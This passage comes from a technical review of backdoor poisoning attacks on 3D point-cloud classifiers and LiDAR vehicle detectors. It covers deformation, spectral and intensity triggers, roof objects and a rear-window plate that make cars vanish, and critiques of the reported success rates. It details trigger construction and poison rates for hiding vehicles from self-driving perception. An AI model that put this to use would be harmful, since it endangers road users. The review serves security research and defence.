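The rescaling in the last row would undo a plain enlargement. Here the second and fourth points have also moved towards the middle, and that change remains. Rescaling also explains how IRBA can enlarge by a factor of 5 without producing giant objects. *iBA* (Bian, Tian and Liu, 2024), which reran the attack, notes that the enlargement comes before each object is scaled to a standard size.

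Every poisoned sample uses the same settings, but the anchors depend on the object, so a chair and a lamp bend differently. The network therefore has to learn a style of deformation rather than one fixed displacement.

Gao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data. IRBA's ASR ranged from 90.5% to 99.2% across ModelNet10, ModelNet40 and ShapeNetPart and the four networks used in *PointBA*. In the same tests, the ASR was 91.4–98.3% for the 10° rotation and 99.4–100% for the ball. IRBA was no more successful than these older triggers on unprocessed data, but it survived filtering and random rotations much better.

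The attack still works with much weaker deformation. On ModelNet10, a rotation of 2° and an enlargement of 2 gave an attack success rate of about 90%, and increasing both settings above 8 raised it above 99%. Using fewer anchors also raised the success rate but bent the objects more unevenly.

### Reconstruction errors as a trigger

Gao and colleagues designed their deformation by hand, while iBA, an attack by Bian and colleagues, produces one with an autoencoder. This kind of neural network compresses its input into a short code, then rebuilds an approximation of the input from that code. The one in iBA reduces an object of 1,024 points to 512 numbers, then rebuilds it by folding a flat grid of 32 by 32 points into shape. The copy has slight distortions and traces of the grid. The attacker replaces a few training objects with such copies and labels them as the target class.

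With 2% of the data poisoned, iBA's ASR was at least 98.8% on PointNet++, DGCNN, PointCNN and the transformer network PCT. On PointNet it was 81–95%. Bian and colleagues suggest it was lower there because PointNet is less sensitive to fine geometric detail, where many of the reconstruction errors lie.

Another of their experiments supports this. They replaced the folding autoencoder with a more accurate one based on diffusion, which halved the average geometric error of the copies on ModelNet10. The ASR on PointNet fell from 81.3% to 4.3%, but it remained at 94.3% on PointNet++ and 97.9% on DGCNN. A less visible trigger may therefore work only on some networks, which makes it risky for an attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture. But the folding autoencoder reproduces thin parts such as chair legs poorly, and a reviewer might notice.

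Bian and colleagues also weakened the trigger by blending the original shape with the copy. On PointNet++ and DGCNN, an intensity of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 was enough.

### Changes in the graph spectrum

Two other attacks alter the object's shape through its spectrum, roughly as an equaliser alters the bass and treble of a recording. *Invisible Backdoor Attack Against 3D Point Cloud Classifier in Graph Spectral Domain* presents IBAPC, which changes the spectrum of the whole object. SPBA, which Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*, changes the spectra of small patches instead.

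To obtain a spectrum, the algorithm links each point to its nearest neighbours (ten in SPBA). It writes the links as a matrix A, with the number of links at each point in a diagonal matrix D. The eigenvectors of L = D − A, collected in a matrix U, serve as the frequencies. The attacker converts the coordinates S, adds the trigger ξ and converts back:

S′ = U(UᵀS + ξ).

Two linked points, both at height 0, illustrate what the frequencies mean. Their low-frequency eigenvector is (1, 1)/√2, and their high-frequency one is (1, −1)/√2. Adding 0.1 to the low component raises both points to 0.07, which shifts the pair without changing its shape. Adding 0.1 to the high component raises one point to 0.07 and lowers the other to −0.07, which makes the surface rougher. With many points, low frequencies control the overall shape and high frequencies control the fine detail.

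SPBA first selects 32 centres spread over the object and forms a patch from the 32 points nearest to each. It then looks for patches where the curvature varies a great deal, on the theory that people notice changes less in complicated areas than on smooth ones. For a point x with surface normal n, Feng and colleagues measure curvature as

C(x) = mean over neighbours q of |cos(angle between q − x and n)|.

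This is zero on a flat surface, since every neighbour lies at a right angle to the normal. A patch's score depends on how much C varies around its points, so a car roof would score low and the area around a wing mirror would score higher. SPBA applies the same trigger to only the 16 highest-scoring patches. The attack is less local than its name suggests, since changing these overlapping patches alters 452 of the 1,024 points on average.

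Choosing patches by curvature rather than at random helped only slightly. It raised the average attack success rate on ModelNet40 from 96.4% to 97.6% and lowered the geometric error by about a sixth. The method's clearer advantage was that it needed about 64 times less computation than IBAPC.

Both spectral attacks learn the trigger while training the victim model. The attacker in SPBA knows the network's architecture and controls the training process, as a dishonest supplier of trained models might. SPBA's results therefore don't show what an attacker who only contributes training data could achieve.

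The table compares success rates on ModelNet40. Each range covers the networks in that study, which are not the same in all three.

| Trigger | Gao and colleagues, 10% poisoned | Bian and colleagues, 2% poisoned | Feng and colleagues, 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 99.4–100% | 99.8–100% | 95.8–100% |
| 10° rotation | 93.4–95.9% | 78.2–91.3% | 94.8–96.7% |
| IRBA | 93.2–95.7% | 74.2–95.4% | 92.4–98.3% |
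| iBA | – | 82.0–99.8% | – |
| IBAPC | – | – | 91.6–96.6% |
| SPBA | – | – | 96.9–98.0% |

Rotation and IRBA need more poisoned samples than the ball does, probably because a deformed chair still has most of the features of a chair, while a ball in a fixed place adds a new feature. *Information Blackhole* describes a similar difference in autoencoders that an attacker has trained to turn any triggered object into a chosen shape. On ShapeNetPart, the output missed the chosen shape by about 14 times as much with IRBA's trigger as with a ball, because the network tended to rebuild the original object.

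*Good Can Sometimes be Bad* also introduces a trigger that spaces an object's points more evenly over its surface, leaving the surface almost unchanged. It achieved 91.3% against DGCNN on ScanObjectNN, a set of scanned objects. These scans are more realistic than CAD models, but the researchers added the trigger by editing them after scanning. No physical object could carry this trigger, because the scanner determines the spacing of the points.

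### What "imperceptible" means

Most of these papers describe their triggers as imperceptible or stealthy. These terms can mean that the altered geometry differs only slightly from the original, that people don't notice the change, or that filters don't remove it.

The most common geometric measure is the Chamfer distance. It matches each point in one cloud to the nearest point in the other, in both directions. One common version uses squared distances:

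CD(X, Y) = mean over x of min ‖x − y‖² + mean over y of min ‖y − x‖².

For X = {(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0)} and Y = {(0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0.1)}, the first points coincide and the second points are 0.1 apart, so each mean squared distance is (0 + 0.01)/2 = 0.005 and the Chamfer distance is 0.01. Because the measure uses only the distance from each point to its nearest neighbor in the other set, it can stay small when an object moves. Turning a round bottle by 10° about its axis moves nearly every point but leaves the Chamfer distance close to zero.

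The Hausdorff distance is the largest of all the nearest-point distances, 0.1 in this example. It can rank triggers quite differently from the Chamfer distance. In Bian and colleagues' tests on ModelNet40, the ball had a slightly lower Chamfer distance than IRBA because it involved only 2% of the points. But its Hausdorff distance was more than three times as high (0.47 versus 0.14) because those few points were far from the object.

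Chamfer distances also vary between papers for what should be the same trigger. These are the values for ModelNet40, multiplied by 1,000:

| Trigger | Gao and colleagues | Bian and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | *Good Can Sometimes be Bad* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 11.4 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| 10° rotation | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | – |
| IRBA | 5.2 | 4.7 | 18.5 | 20.9 |
| NRBdoor | – | – | – | 8.5 |
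| iBA | – | 2.0 | – | – |
| IBAPC (average) | – | – | 1.5 | – |
| SPBA (average) | – | – | 1.1 | – |
| Even spacing | – | – | – | 4.0 |

IRBA's Chamfer distance is less than half the ball's in IRBA's own paper, but more than four times the ball's in the two most recent papers. Differences in the balls' size and position explain some of this. Differences in scaling may explain more, since doubling all the coordinates quadruples a squared distance, and Feng and colleagues' values for both rotation and IRBA are roughly four times those of Gao and colleagues. A Chamfer distance is therefore meaningful only when compared with others from the same study.

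Tests with people are no more consistent. Gao and colleagues showed 20 participants clean and poisoned objects and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely it was that someone had modified each one. IRBA scored between 1.4 and 2.4, depending on the dataset, and the ball scored 4.8 or 4.9. Feng and colleagues also recruited 20 people, all with a background in computer science, but showed them the clean original beside the poisoned versions. IRBA scored 4.05, the 10° rotation 3.33 and SPBA 1.53. Seeing the original probably made the changes easier to spot. Someone reviewing a dataset would not normally have it, so Gao and colleagues' design is closer to a real inspection.

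In *Good Can Sometimes be Bad*, participants chose the best-looking of four point clouds. They picked the evenly spaced trigger in 81% of the questions that included it, and clean objects in 19% of the questions that included those. This shows that the trigger is attractive, but not that it is invisible. Participants picked out the poisoned object so often that a reviewer who knew what to look for could probably do so too.

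A smooth deformation creates few of the stray points that outlier filters remove, but a program designed to find deformations might still detect it.

A defender could also check whether the points in a real LiDAR scan lie on the fixed vertical angles of the sensor's lasers, as genuine returns in KITTI must. If an attacker rotates a car in a scan file, a point 1 m below the sensor might move from 10 m away to 10.34 m, which changes its vertical angle from 5.71° to 5.52° below the horizontal. Neighbouring lasers in that region are a third of a degree apart, so the point now lies between two rows, where the sensor could not have recorded it. A simple program could detect this, though a person would probably miss it. A careful attacker could avoid the problem by calculating where the beams would have struck the rotated car.

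### Whether such triggers could occur on a road

A rotation about the vertical axis would make a poor trigger in traffic. Vehicles turn, change lanes and park at all angles, and a detector has to report their heading as part of its normal output. If headings were evenly distributed and the backdoor responded to any car within 2° of the trigger angle, about one clean car in 90 would match the trigger by accident. As with the pedestrians' backpacks, the correct labels on these cars would counteract the backdoor. If the network learned it anyway, it would misclassify ordinary cars often enough for a developer to notice. Results with CAD models are consistent with this. Gao and colleagues found that the ASR of a 10° trigger fell from 97.5% to 11.7% when they widened the random rotations used in training from at most 10° to at most 20°.

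Tilting a car is a more plausible trigger, because it happens less often. Li and colleagues give an example in which the network labels a car tilted slightly upwards as a plant, although their main tests rotate objects only about the z-axis. Tilting a car with a 2.6 m wheelbase by 10° would require raising its front wheels 45 cm above the rear ones. A recovery truck or a steep ramp could do that, and a car on an 18% slope has about the same tilt relative to a sensor on level ground. The trigger would be physically simple, but it would also activate by accident in hilly places.

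Deforming a real car is much harder than deforming its point cloud. IRBA, iBA and SPBA calculate a new position for every point from a complete model of the object. A LiDAR scan shows only one side of a car, so the same algorithm would select different anchors or patches as the car turned. A physical version would need one fixed shape that worked as a trigger from every direction. Both Gao and colleagues and Bian and colleagues suggest 3D printing, which is feasible for a chair-sized object but hardly for a car. An attacker could attach moulded panels or a padded cover instead, but the trigger would then be an added object rather than a deformation.

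Bian and colleagues came closest to testing this by turning their poisoned ModelNet10 objects back into solid surfaces and simulating two scanners. With the simulated handheld scanner, which covers the whole surface evenly, the attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 66.1%. This suggests that about a third of the trigger's success depended on how the points were arranged rather than on the object's shape.

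Bian and colleagues imitated LiDAR by sampling each object in ten horizontal layers. On a car 1.5 m high, the layers would be about 15 cm apart, which is the spacing of KITTI's upper lasers at 26 m. The attack success rate was 89.9%, but accuracy on clean objects fell from 94.0% to 41.5%. The network may already be giving many clean objects the target label, so the trigger might not account for the whole 89.9%. The simulated layers also go all the way around the object, which Bian and colleagues acknowledge is unlike a real scan.

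Nobody appears to have tested a deformation trigger with a real object and a real LiDAR sensor, or against a detector for driving. Gao and colleagues ran their experiments only in the laboratory, and Feng and colleagues describe their trigger as purely digital. Against a detector, all these attacks would also lose the advantage of having many points per object. The classifiers received about 1,000 points per object, so even a small bend covered hundreds of them. By the earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor, the rear of a car 40 m away produces about 90 points.

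## Objects placed on vehicles to hide them from detectors

A backdoor that hides a car from a detector must make the network output nothing where the sensor has recorded a car, whereas a backdoored classifier always outputs a label, even if the trigger makes it the wrong one.

Hiding a vehicle from a detector is harder than changing one label. A detector makes many overlapping predictions for each object, then discards those with low confidence and removes duplicates. The vehicle disappears only if the detector discards every prediction for it.

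Backdoor attacks on camera-image detectors can add a false prediction without removing the correct one. *BadDet* (Chan, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduced four backdoor attacks on image detectors, including one that changes the predicted class of an object next to the trigger. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) retested that attack on three detectors. The false class appeared more than 99% of the time, but FCOS, DINO and Faster R-CNN still reported the true class as well for 76%, 58% and 45% of the objects, respectively.

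Many detectors treat "no object" as an extra class, or as a low score for every real class. Dunnett and colleagues therefore describe disappearance as a misclassification in which the attacker's target class is the background. To train a detector to make this error, Chan and colleagues put a trigger in the corner of each target object's bounding box and removed the box from the annotations. Zhang and colleagues falsified LiDAR annotations in the same way.

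### Choosing an object and a place on the roof

Zhang and colleagues describe a scenario in which a self-driving vehicle approaches a car with an object on its roof, fails to detect the car and hits it from behind. The attacker might want to commit insurance fraud or discredit a competing company, and prepares by contributing poisoned scans to the training data.

Zhang and colleagues chose the roof because an object there is easy to place and other vehicles rarely block the sensor's view of it. They generated the trigger's points by ray casting, which calculates where the sensor's beams would strike the object. A ball, bag or box produces a different cluster of points from each direction, so the calculation accounts for the angle between the sensor and the trigger.

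The attacker then uses a surrogate model to find the best position c for the trigger:

maximise the sum over scans x of D(f(x), f(x with the trigger at c)), subject to d(c, v) < ε.

Here f averages the surrogate's features over the part of the scan that contains the car. D is the distance between the two sets of features, v is the centre of the car, and the limit ε keeps the trigger on the roof. Summing over many scans favours a position that works in different surroundings.

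In their attack on classifiers, Xiang and colleagues looked for a position that made the target class slightly more probable. Zhang and colleagues' formula has no target class and favors a change in features in any direction. The detector then learns from the false annotations how to respond to that change.

PIXOR, the main detector in these experiments, makes the search harder because each cell in its input grid is 1 if it contains a point and 0 if it is empty. Moving the trigger by a centimetre usually changes no cell, so there is no gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 with a smooth approximation during the search.

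Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to some of the vehicles in each poisoned scan and deletes their boxes. Vehicles without triggers keep theirs.

### Results on KITTI scans

Zhang and colleagues added about 520 poisoned scans to 3,187 clean KITTI scans, making 14% of the training set poisoned. They tested balls of three sizes, at the optimised position and at random positions on the roof. The attack success rate (ASR) again includes vehicles the detector would have missed anyway.

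| Radius of ball | ASR, random position | ASR, optimised position | Loss of recall on clean scans, optimised position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 53% | 71% | 2% |
| 0.3 m | 60% | 85% | 1% |
| 0.4 m | 74% | 92% | 7% |

Optimising the ball's position raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 18 to 25 percentage points. Moving the ball by up to 0.3 m after training lowered the ASR only slightly, so the best position seems to be a fairly broad area of the roof.

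The attack was less reliable with fewer poisoned scans, with an ASR above 50% at a poison rate of 2% and above 70% at 6%. The ASR was 96% in 50 scans where several vehicles carried the trigger at once. At the 14% rate, the attack hid 83% of vehicles from PointPillars and 63% from VoxelNet, a difference that Zhang and colleagues tentatively attribute to VoxelNet's more varied training data.

They also trained PIXOR with one object and tested it with another. The areas in this table are for objects standing upright and facing the sensor.

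| Object in the test | Area | Trained with ball | Trained with cylinder | Trained with cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, 0.4 m radius | 0.50 m² | 92% | 80% | 91% |
| Cylinder, 0.4 m radius, 0.8 m high | 0.64 m² | 89% | 89% | 91% |
| Cube, 0.4 m sides | 0.16 m² | 52% | 39% | 68% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the attack works with balls and cylinders but less well with cubes. However, the cube had less than a third of the ball's area, so the test doesn't separate shape from size. Size looks like the better explanation. The detector trained with cubes missed 91% of vehicles carrying a ball, but only 68% of those carrying the cube it had trained on. Likewise, a detector trained with a 0.3 m ball had an attack success rate of 85% with that ball and 94% with a 0.4 m one.

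The backdoor may therefore respond to almost any large cluster of points above a roof. An attacker would then not need to match the original object, but ordinary luggage could also activate the backdoor by accident. The clean test scans would reveal these accidental activations only if they contained enough vehicles with luggage on top. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the same objects on an unpoisoned detector as a control.

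A map made for one vehicle shows how PIXOR's confidence would respond to points in each cell. In the backdoored model, points at the trigger's position strongly lowered the confidence that a vehicle was present, which suggests that the network had learned to treat points there as evidence against a car.

### Fake vehicles without labels

Deleting boxes leaves visible cars unlabelled in the training data, which a reviewer could easily notice by comparing the boxes with the scan. Zhang and colleagues designed a second version of the attack to avoid this. It keeps the box on every real vehicle and places the triggers on fake vehicles, which are clusters of points that resemble cars to the network but not to people.

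To make a fake v′, the attacker starts with the points of a real car v, moves them at random and then adjusts them to

minimise D(f(x), f(x with v′ in place of v)) − λ · d(v, v′).

The first term keeps the fake's features close to those of the real car. The second rewards visual difference, which Zhang and colleagues measure by dividing the space around the car into small cells and comparing which cells contain points. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms.

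A fake cluster of points in the middle of an empty road would still look suspicious, so the attacker divides the scan into car-sized blocks, finds the block whose point density is closest to that of the fake, and replaces its contents with the fake. The attacker leaves the fake, which has the trigger on top, without a bounding box, so during training the detector learns to treat something with the features of a car and an object above it as background.

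Parsons and Li classify Zhang and colleagues' work as dirty-label poisoning. That is clearly right for the version that deletes boxes, but less clearly so for this one, because the attacker falsifies the scan while the annotations correctly show where the real vehicles are.

The fakes were less effective on KITTI. With a 0.4 m ball and the same poison rate, the ASR was 63% with one copy of each fake, 70% with two and 75% with three, compared with 92% for deleted boxes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the remaining differences between the features of fake and real vehicles.

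Fifty participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to test whether people would notice the fakes, were asked to find all the vehicles in 50 scans. The scans contained 213 fakes, and ten people looked at each scan. Only 13.5% of the observations identified the fakes as vehicles.

The attack is easier to discover than this figure suggests, because each scan contained about four fakes. If an observation means one person looking at one fake, and each fake has an independent 13.5% chance of being recognised, a reviewer would spot at least one in about 46% of the scans. A reviewer checking hundreds of poisoned scans would almost certainly find some fakes.

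The survey also has no baseline, because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the real vehicles the participants found. People unused to LiDAR scans may have missed many of those too. The participants were also not asked to look for anything unnatural. A program might detect the randomly displaced points better than a person, since many would fall between the sensor's rows of beams, like the points of a rotated car.

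### Road tests

For the outdoor tests, Zhang and colleagues mounted an Ouster OS1-64 LiDAR on the roof of a car, about 1.8 m above the ground. They drove towards a black Honda sedan from the left, the right and behind, starting 30 m away and ending at 5 m. They again used PIXOR as the detector with a 14% poison rate, and trained it with simulated triggers shaped like the objects they planned to use, a cargo bag (1.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 m) and an exercise ball (0.4 m radius).

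| Object on the sedan | Frames | ASR, deleted boxes | ASR, fake vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cargo bag | 187 | 96% | 94% |
| Cargo bag, moved 0.1 m to either side | 427 | 92% | 89% |
| Cargo bag, sedan moving | 256 | 95% | 93% |
| Cardboard cube with 0.4 m sides, in place of the bag | 194 | 76% | 68% |
| Suitcase, 0.71 × 0.47 × 0.27 m, in place of the bag | 191 | 76% | 65% |
| Exercise ball | 130 | 97% | 89% |
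| Exercise ball, moved 0.3 m | 152 | 90% | – |
| Exercise ball, another car passing | 177 | 92% | 90% |

The detector still found the passing car, so the trigger did not disable detection altogether. On 187 frames of the sedan without the bag, the version with deleted boxes had 6% lower recall than an unpoisoned model, and the version with fakes had 7% lower recall.

These are strong results for a physical trigger. The simulated points were close enough to those of real objects for the backdoor to work, even though the road tests used a different make of LiDAR from KITTI's. The substitute objects fit the pattern in the digital tests. The cube's face is 0.16 m², while the bag shows at least 0.40 m² if it lies flat, and the ASR fell by 20 points.

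The 187 frames provide less evidence than 187 independent trials would, because consecutive frames of the same approach are nearly identical. At ten scans a second, a sensor records 187 frames in under 19 seconds. Zhang and colleagues used only one target car and do not say how many separate approaches they made.

They also do not break the results down by distance, which matters more for safety than the overall percentage. In the first test, the detector found the sedan in about seven of the 187 frames. If these came at 25 m, the vehicle might have had time to brake, but at 5 m it probably would not have. A driving system normally combines detections over time, so its reaction to a few isolated ones would depend on its tracking software, which the experiment did not include.

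The ASR for the ball was higher on the road (97%) than on KITTI (92%), although simulated triggers usually work better in digital attacks. The road test was easier in one respect, because the sedan was never more than 30 m away, while KITTI scans include more distant vehicles. The detector has less of the trigger to recognise at those distances. By the earlier estimate for KITTI's sensor, a ball of this size produces about 32 returns at 30 m and 18 at 40 m.

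### Smaller triggers and BadLiDet

*BadFusion* (Chaturvedi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) criticises the bag and the ball as so large that they are impractical and easy to notice. This is fair for the ball, since few people drive with one on the roof, but a cargo bag is unremarkable despite its size. Other drivers use cargo bags too, which is a drawback for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues found that adding correctly labelled cars with roof objects to the training data lowered the attack success rate.

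The plate in the MOBA attack, which goes on the rear window, is much smaller. Chaturvedi and colleagues compared it with their own versions of two earlier attacks, Zhang and colleagues' and one by Li, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLiDet*. On recordings of a real plate, the ASR of Zhang and colleagues' method was 43% against VoxelNet, 34% against SECOND and 40% against PointPillars. For BadLiDet, it was 50%, 40% and 46%. (The running text of the MOBA paper swaps the names of the two attacks, so these figures follow its table.)

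The low figures do not contradict the road tests. To compare all the attacks under the same conditions, Chaturvedi and colleagues replaced the roof object with their own small plate, put it in a different place, and tried to shrink the predicted boxes instead of removing them. A result of 43% means that the boxes lost 43% of their size, not that 43% of the cars disappeared. It suggests that Zhang and colleagues' method needs a large object, but it does not measure how well the cargo bag works.

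*BadLiDet: A Simple Backdoor Attack against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* appeared at the TrustCom conference in 2023. Later descriptions of the attack differ. According to Parsons and Li, it makes small changes directly to the raw points, works on several detectors and does not depend on a particular trigger shape. They count it among the attacks that need false annotations and that remove objects or alter their boxes. Chaturvedi and colleagues also mention manual changes to the points, but elsewhere they group BadLiDet with attacks that place object-like clusters by hand and have too few returns. The MOBA comparison covers only a version of the method that Chaturvedi and colleagues adapted.

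### Whether deleting a box teaches the detector anything

*BadFusion* attacks detectors that combine LiDAR with camera images, using a sticker in the image as the trigger. One of its goals is to make cars disappear. The usual method is to delete the cars' bounding boxes from the training labels, but Chaturvedi and colleagues argue that this leaves training with nothing to optimise. Instead, they keep the box and move its centre closer or farther away.

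The argument is only partly right, because deleting the label removes only the part of the loss that measures errors in a box's position, size and angle. The part that scores whether each anchor (a preset candidate box) contains an object still applies, and it treats the anchors on the unlabelled car as empty road.

*Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes how training an image detector pushes an anchor's confidence towards 0 if the anchor overlaps the labelled objects by less than a threshold.

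PIXOR has no anchors, but it scores each cell of its output map and trains the cells outside labelled boxes in the same way.

Such background examples can have a large effect. Many detectors, including those in *BadFusion*, use focal loss, which gives little weight to examples that the network already gets right. With the usual settings, the loss for a background anchor with score p is

−0.75 · p² · ln(1 − p).

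An anchor on empty road with a score of 0.01 adds about 0.00000075 to the loss. An anchor on an unlabelled car with a score of 0.95 adds about 2.0, as much as 2.7 million of the empty ones. The network can reduce this loss by giving low scores to cars with the trigger, but not by giving low scores to all cars, because that would increase the loss on the clean scans.

Moving a car's labelled box far enough gives the detector the same training signal at the car's real position as deleting the box. PointPillars treats an anchor as background when its overlap with every labelled car is below 0.45. For two aligned boxes of length L, one shifted lengthwise by s, the overlap is (L − s)/(L + s). With L = 3.9 m, the overlap falls below 0.45 when s exceeds about 1.5 m, and an anchor centred on the real car becomes a background example. Unlike deletion, moving the box also trains other anchors to report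 a car at the false position.

Relocation could therefore replace a car with a phantom one nearby instead of removing it. A vehicle behind might then brake unnecessarily if the phantom is too close, or brake late if it is too far away. Chaturvedi and colleagues report that the boxes do disappear from the predictions. Moving boxes closer made 94.7% of them disappear and left a mean average precision (mAP) of 19.0% on triggered data. Moving them farther away made fewer disappear, 89.9%, but the mAP was lower, at 7.0%. If disappearance were the only effect, the second mAP should be higher. Dunnett and colleagues warn that misplaced and duplicate boxes also lower mAP, which makes it a poor measure of disappearance.

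The table lists the success rates for disappearance. MOBA, which Chaturvedi and colleagues published the year after *BadFusion*, returned to deleting boxes and has both the highest and lowest success rates for it.

| Attack | Method of teaching absence | Detector | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof ball | Deleted boxes | PIXOR | 92% |
| Roof ball | Deleted boxes | PointPillars | 83% |
| Roof ball | Deleted boxes | VoxelNet | 63% |
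| Roof ball | Unlabelled fake vehicles | PIXOR | 75% |
| MOBA plate | Deleted boxes | VoxelNet | 95.3% |
| MOBA plate | Deleted boxes | MVX-Net | 58.3% |
| BadFusion sticker | Boxes moved closer | MVX-Net | 94.7% |
| BadFusion sticker | Boxes moved farther away | MVX-Net | 89.9% |

The fake vehicles are perhaps the clearest evidence against the claim. They never had boxes, so the detector could learn only from background examples, and it still missed three-quarters of the real cars with triggers.

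The MVX-Net results favor relocation by more than 30 points, but they come from very different tests, so the gap could have several causes besides the labels. The BadFusion sticker changed the camera images, and Chaturvedi and colleagues tested it on KITTI cars that a clean model could easily detect. For MOBA, they added the trigger to the LiDAR scans but not the images during training, then tested with recordings of a real plate. No study appears to have compared deletion and relocation with the same trigger on the same LiDAR detector.

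Deletion can be unreliable with camera images. Dunnett and colleagues used it to hide objects of any class in photographs, and it worked on 97% of triggered objects with DINO but only 40% with Faster R-CNN and 35% with FCOS. Faster R-CNN may do worse because it trains on a random sample of its anchors and can skip many of those on an unlabelled object. That cannot explain the result for FCOS, which trains on all its background locations with focal loss. A strong training signal therefore does not guarantee that a backdoor will form. The roof ball may be easier to learn than a small patch in a photograph because it is large compared with the car and always in about the same place.

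Shrinking a box to zero width and height, another alternative to deletion, was no more reliable. Its success rates were 98% with DINO, 44% with Faster R-CNN and 29% with FCOS. It also left duplicate detections and phantom boxes near the target. Dunnett and colleagues achieved about 97% or more on all three detectors by adding a loss penalty for confident detections of triggered objects. This requires control of the training process, so an attacker who only supplies data could not do it.

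Deletion can also fail when objects overlap in an image. If a pedestrian stands in front of a car and the attacker deletes only the pedestrian's box, the car's box still covers the trigger and labels that area as an object. *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) deals with this by poisoning every box that overlaps the first, then every box that overlaps those, and so on. Overlap is much less of a problem for LiDAR detectors because two vehicles cannot occupy the same space, so their 3D boxes rarely overlap.

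### Pedestrians and cyclists

Zhang and colleagues hid only vehicles in their experiments. They suggest that the same method could hide a pedestrian, or a bicycle with a suitcase on its back seat, but leave this to future work. The MOBA and BadFusion experiments also concern vehicles.

Parsons and Li attacked detections of pedestrians and cyclists, but only by editing KITTI scans, and they mainly aimed to make the detector report a car instead. Nobody appears to have shown that a backdoor can hide a pedestrian or cyclist in a test with a real object and a real LiDAR sensor.

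The results for cars are a poor guide to whether a carried object would hide a pedestrian. A ball of 0.4 m radius has about a fifth of the area of a car's rear, but nearly 60% of the area of a pedestrian 0.5 m wide and 1.7 m tall. Carrying one would greatly change the pedestrian's outline and could hide part of the body, so even a clean detector might miss the pedestrian. A smaller object would avoid this but produce fewer returns. KITTI's sensor would record only about four or five points from a ball of 0.1 m radius at 20 m.

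## Reflected intensity as the trigger

A small object produces few returns, so a detector can learn little from its shape. But each return also has an intensity, which measures how strongly the surface reflected the laser, and an attacker can use that value as the trigger. The trigger's points may lie where an ordinary object would put them, so a small flat object can work as the trigger.

This kind of trigger works only if the network uses intensity. PointPillars and similar detectors take intensity as a fourth input alongside each point's three coordinates, though it may not help them much. In tests of *BirdNet* (2018), an early bird's-eye-view detector, intensity was less useful than the other two inputs, height and point density, though the detector did best with all three.

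Research on physical attacks has mostly focused on shape. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) sets the reflectivity of every point to zero to isolate the effect of geometry.

### Shifting intensity values in a file

SRBA, the attack in *Stealthy and Robust Backdoor Attack against 3D Point Clouds*, is purely digital and targets classifiers. The attacker selects w points spread over an object, leaves their coordinates alone and adds the same number s to another recorded feature f:

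(x, y, z, f) → (x, y, z, clip(f + s)).

The clip function keeps the result within the feature's usual range. With s = 0.2 and intensities between 0 and 1, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.5 and a value of 0.9 becomes 1. On KITTI objects, f is intensity. Only the KITTI results concern reflected light, because ModelNet10 and ModelNet40 consist of CAD models, which have no intensities. On those two datasets, the attack shifts the surface normals, which record the direction each part of the surface faces.

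To choose s, the attacker minimises

sum of the surrogate's losses on poisoned samples + λ|s|,

where λ sets the penalty for a large shift. The attacker tries a value, trains a surrogate model for a few epochs on data poisoned with it and records the loss. A statistical model of the results so far then suggests the next value to try. This method, Bayesian optimisation, needs no access to the victim's network. The search may not be essential, because most of the values worked in 50 runs with randomly chosen shifts.

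With 5% of the KITTI objects poisoned, SRBA's attack success rate (ASR) was 98.4–99.5% on six networks. In the same tests, the ASR was 93–100% with a ball as the trigger, 63–92% with a rotation and 59–90% with the IRBA deformation. Accuracy on clean objects fell by at most 0.7 percentage points. When every class had its own target class, SRBA's ASR dropped to 73–83%.

Shifting the intensity of only 100 of an object's 1,024 points was enough for an ASR of about 80% against PointNet. Seven preprocessing operations that remove, rotate, scale or move points had almost no effect, leaving the ASR at 99.6%, because none of them changes intensity. A plot of the coordinates looks the same before and after poisoning, although a reviewer who coloured the points by intensity might notice the difference.

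One defence adds random noise to the intensities during training. With this defence, the attack success rate on KITTI was 83–84% when the attacker had shifted between 200 and 800 points, but only 33% when all 1,024 had been shifted. The defence seems to add the same random value to every point of an object, which would preserve the contrast between shifted and unshifted points, so the network could still learn it. If the attacker shifts every point, there is no such contrast, and the noise gives some clean objects a similar overall brightness.

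This makes a physical version difficult. A uniformly brighter car could just have different paint, so the trigger would probably need a contrast between parts of the car. SRBA creates this contrast by selecting scattered points in a file, but on the road the beams strike different spots in every scan. An attacker would need reflective patches large enough for the sensor to hit reliably. The SRBA experiments included no real objects or detectors.

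### A plate on the rear window

The trigger in MOBA, by Chaturvedi and colleagues, is a single 0.2 m by 0.3 m plate that looks like a "Baby on Board" decal on a car's rear window. Most of the experiments aim to shrink the predicted box around the car.

Chaturvedi and colleagues chose the rear window partly because decals are common there and partly because glass gives few returns. Glass transmits some of the light and reflects some of it like a mirror, as *Detection and Utilization of Reflections in LiDAR Scans* describes, so little comes back to the sensor. A plate adds a compact group of points with a particular intensity to a place that is usually almost empty, so the detector could learn the presence of the points, their intensity, or both.

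For the poisoned training scans, Chaturvedi and colleagues simulate the plate as a flat grid of points. At distance d, the numbers of points across its width w and height h are

n_w = max(m, k·w/d) and n_h = max(m, k·h/d),

where k depends on the sensor's resolution and m is a minimum. The total falls with the square of the distance, as it does for a real object, until it reaches the minimum. Beyond that distance, the simulated plate has more points than a real one would. An optical model supplies the intensity.

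### The reflectance model

A mirror-like surface sends a laser pulse back to the sensor only when it faces the sensor almost squarely. A matte surface scatters light widely, so the sensor receives some of it from most angles. Lambert's model, the simplest description of a matte surface, assumes that it looks equally bright from every direction. In *Generalization of Lambert's Reflectance Model* (1994), Oren and Nayar showed that rough surfaces such as plaster and sand look brighter as the viewer moves towards the light source. They modelled such a surface as a mass of tiny V-shaped grooves with matte sides.

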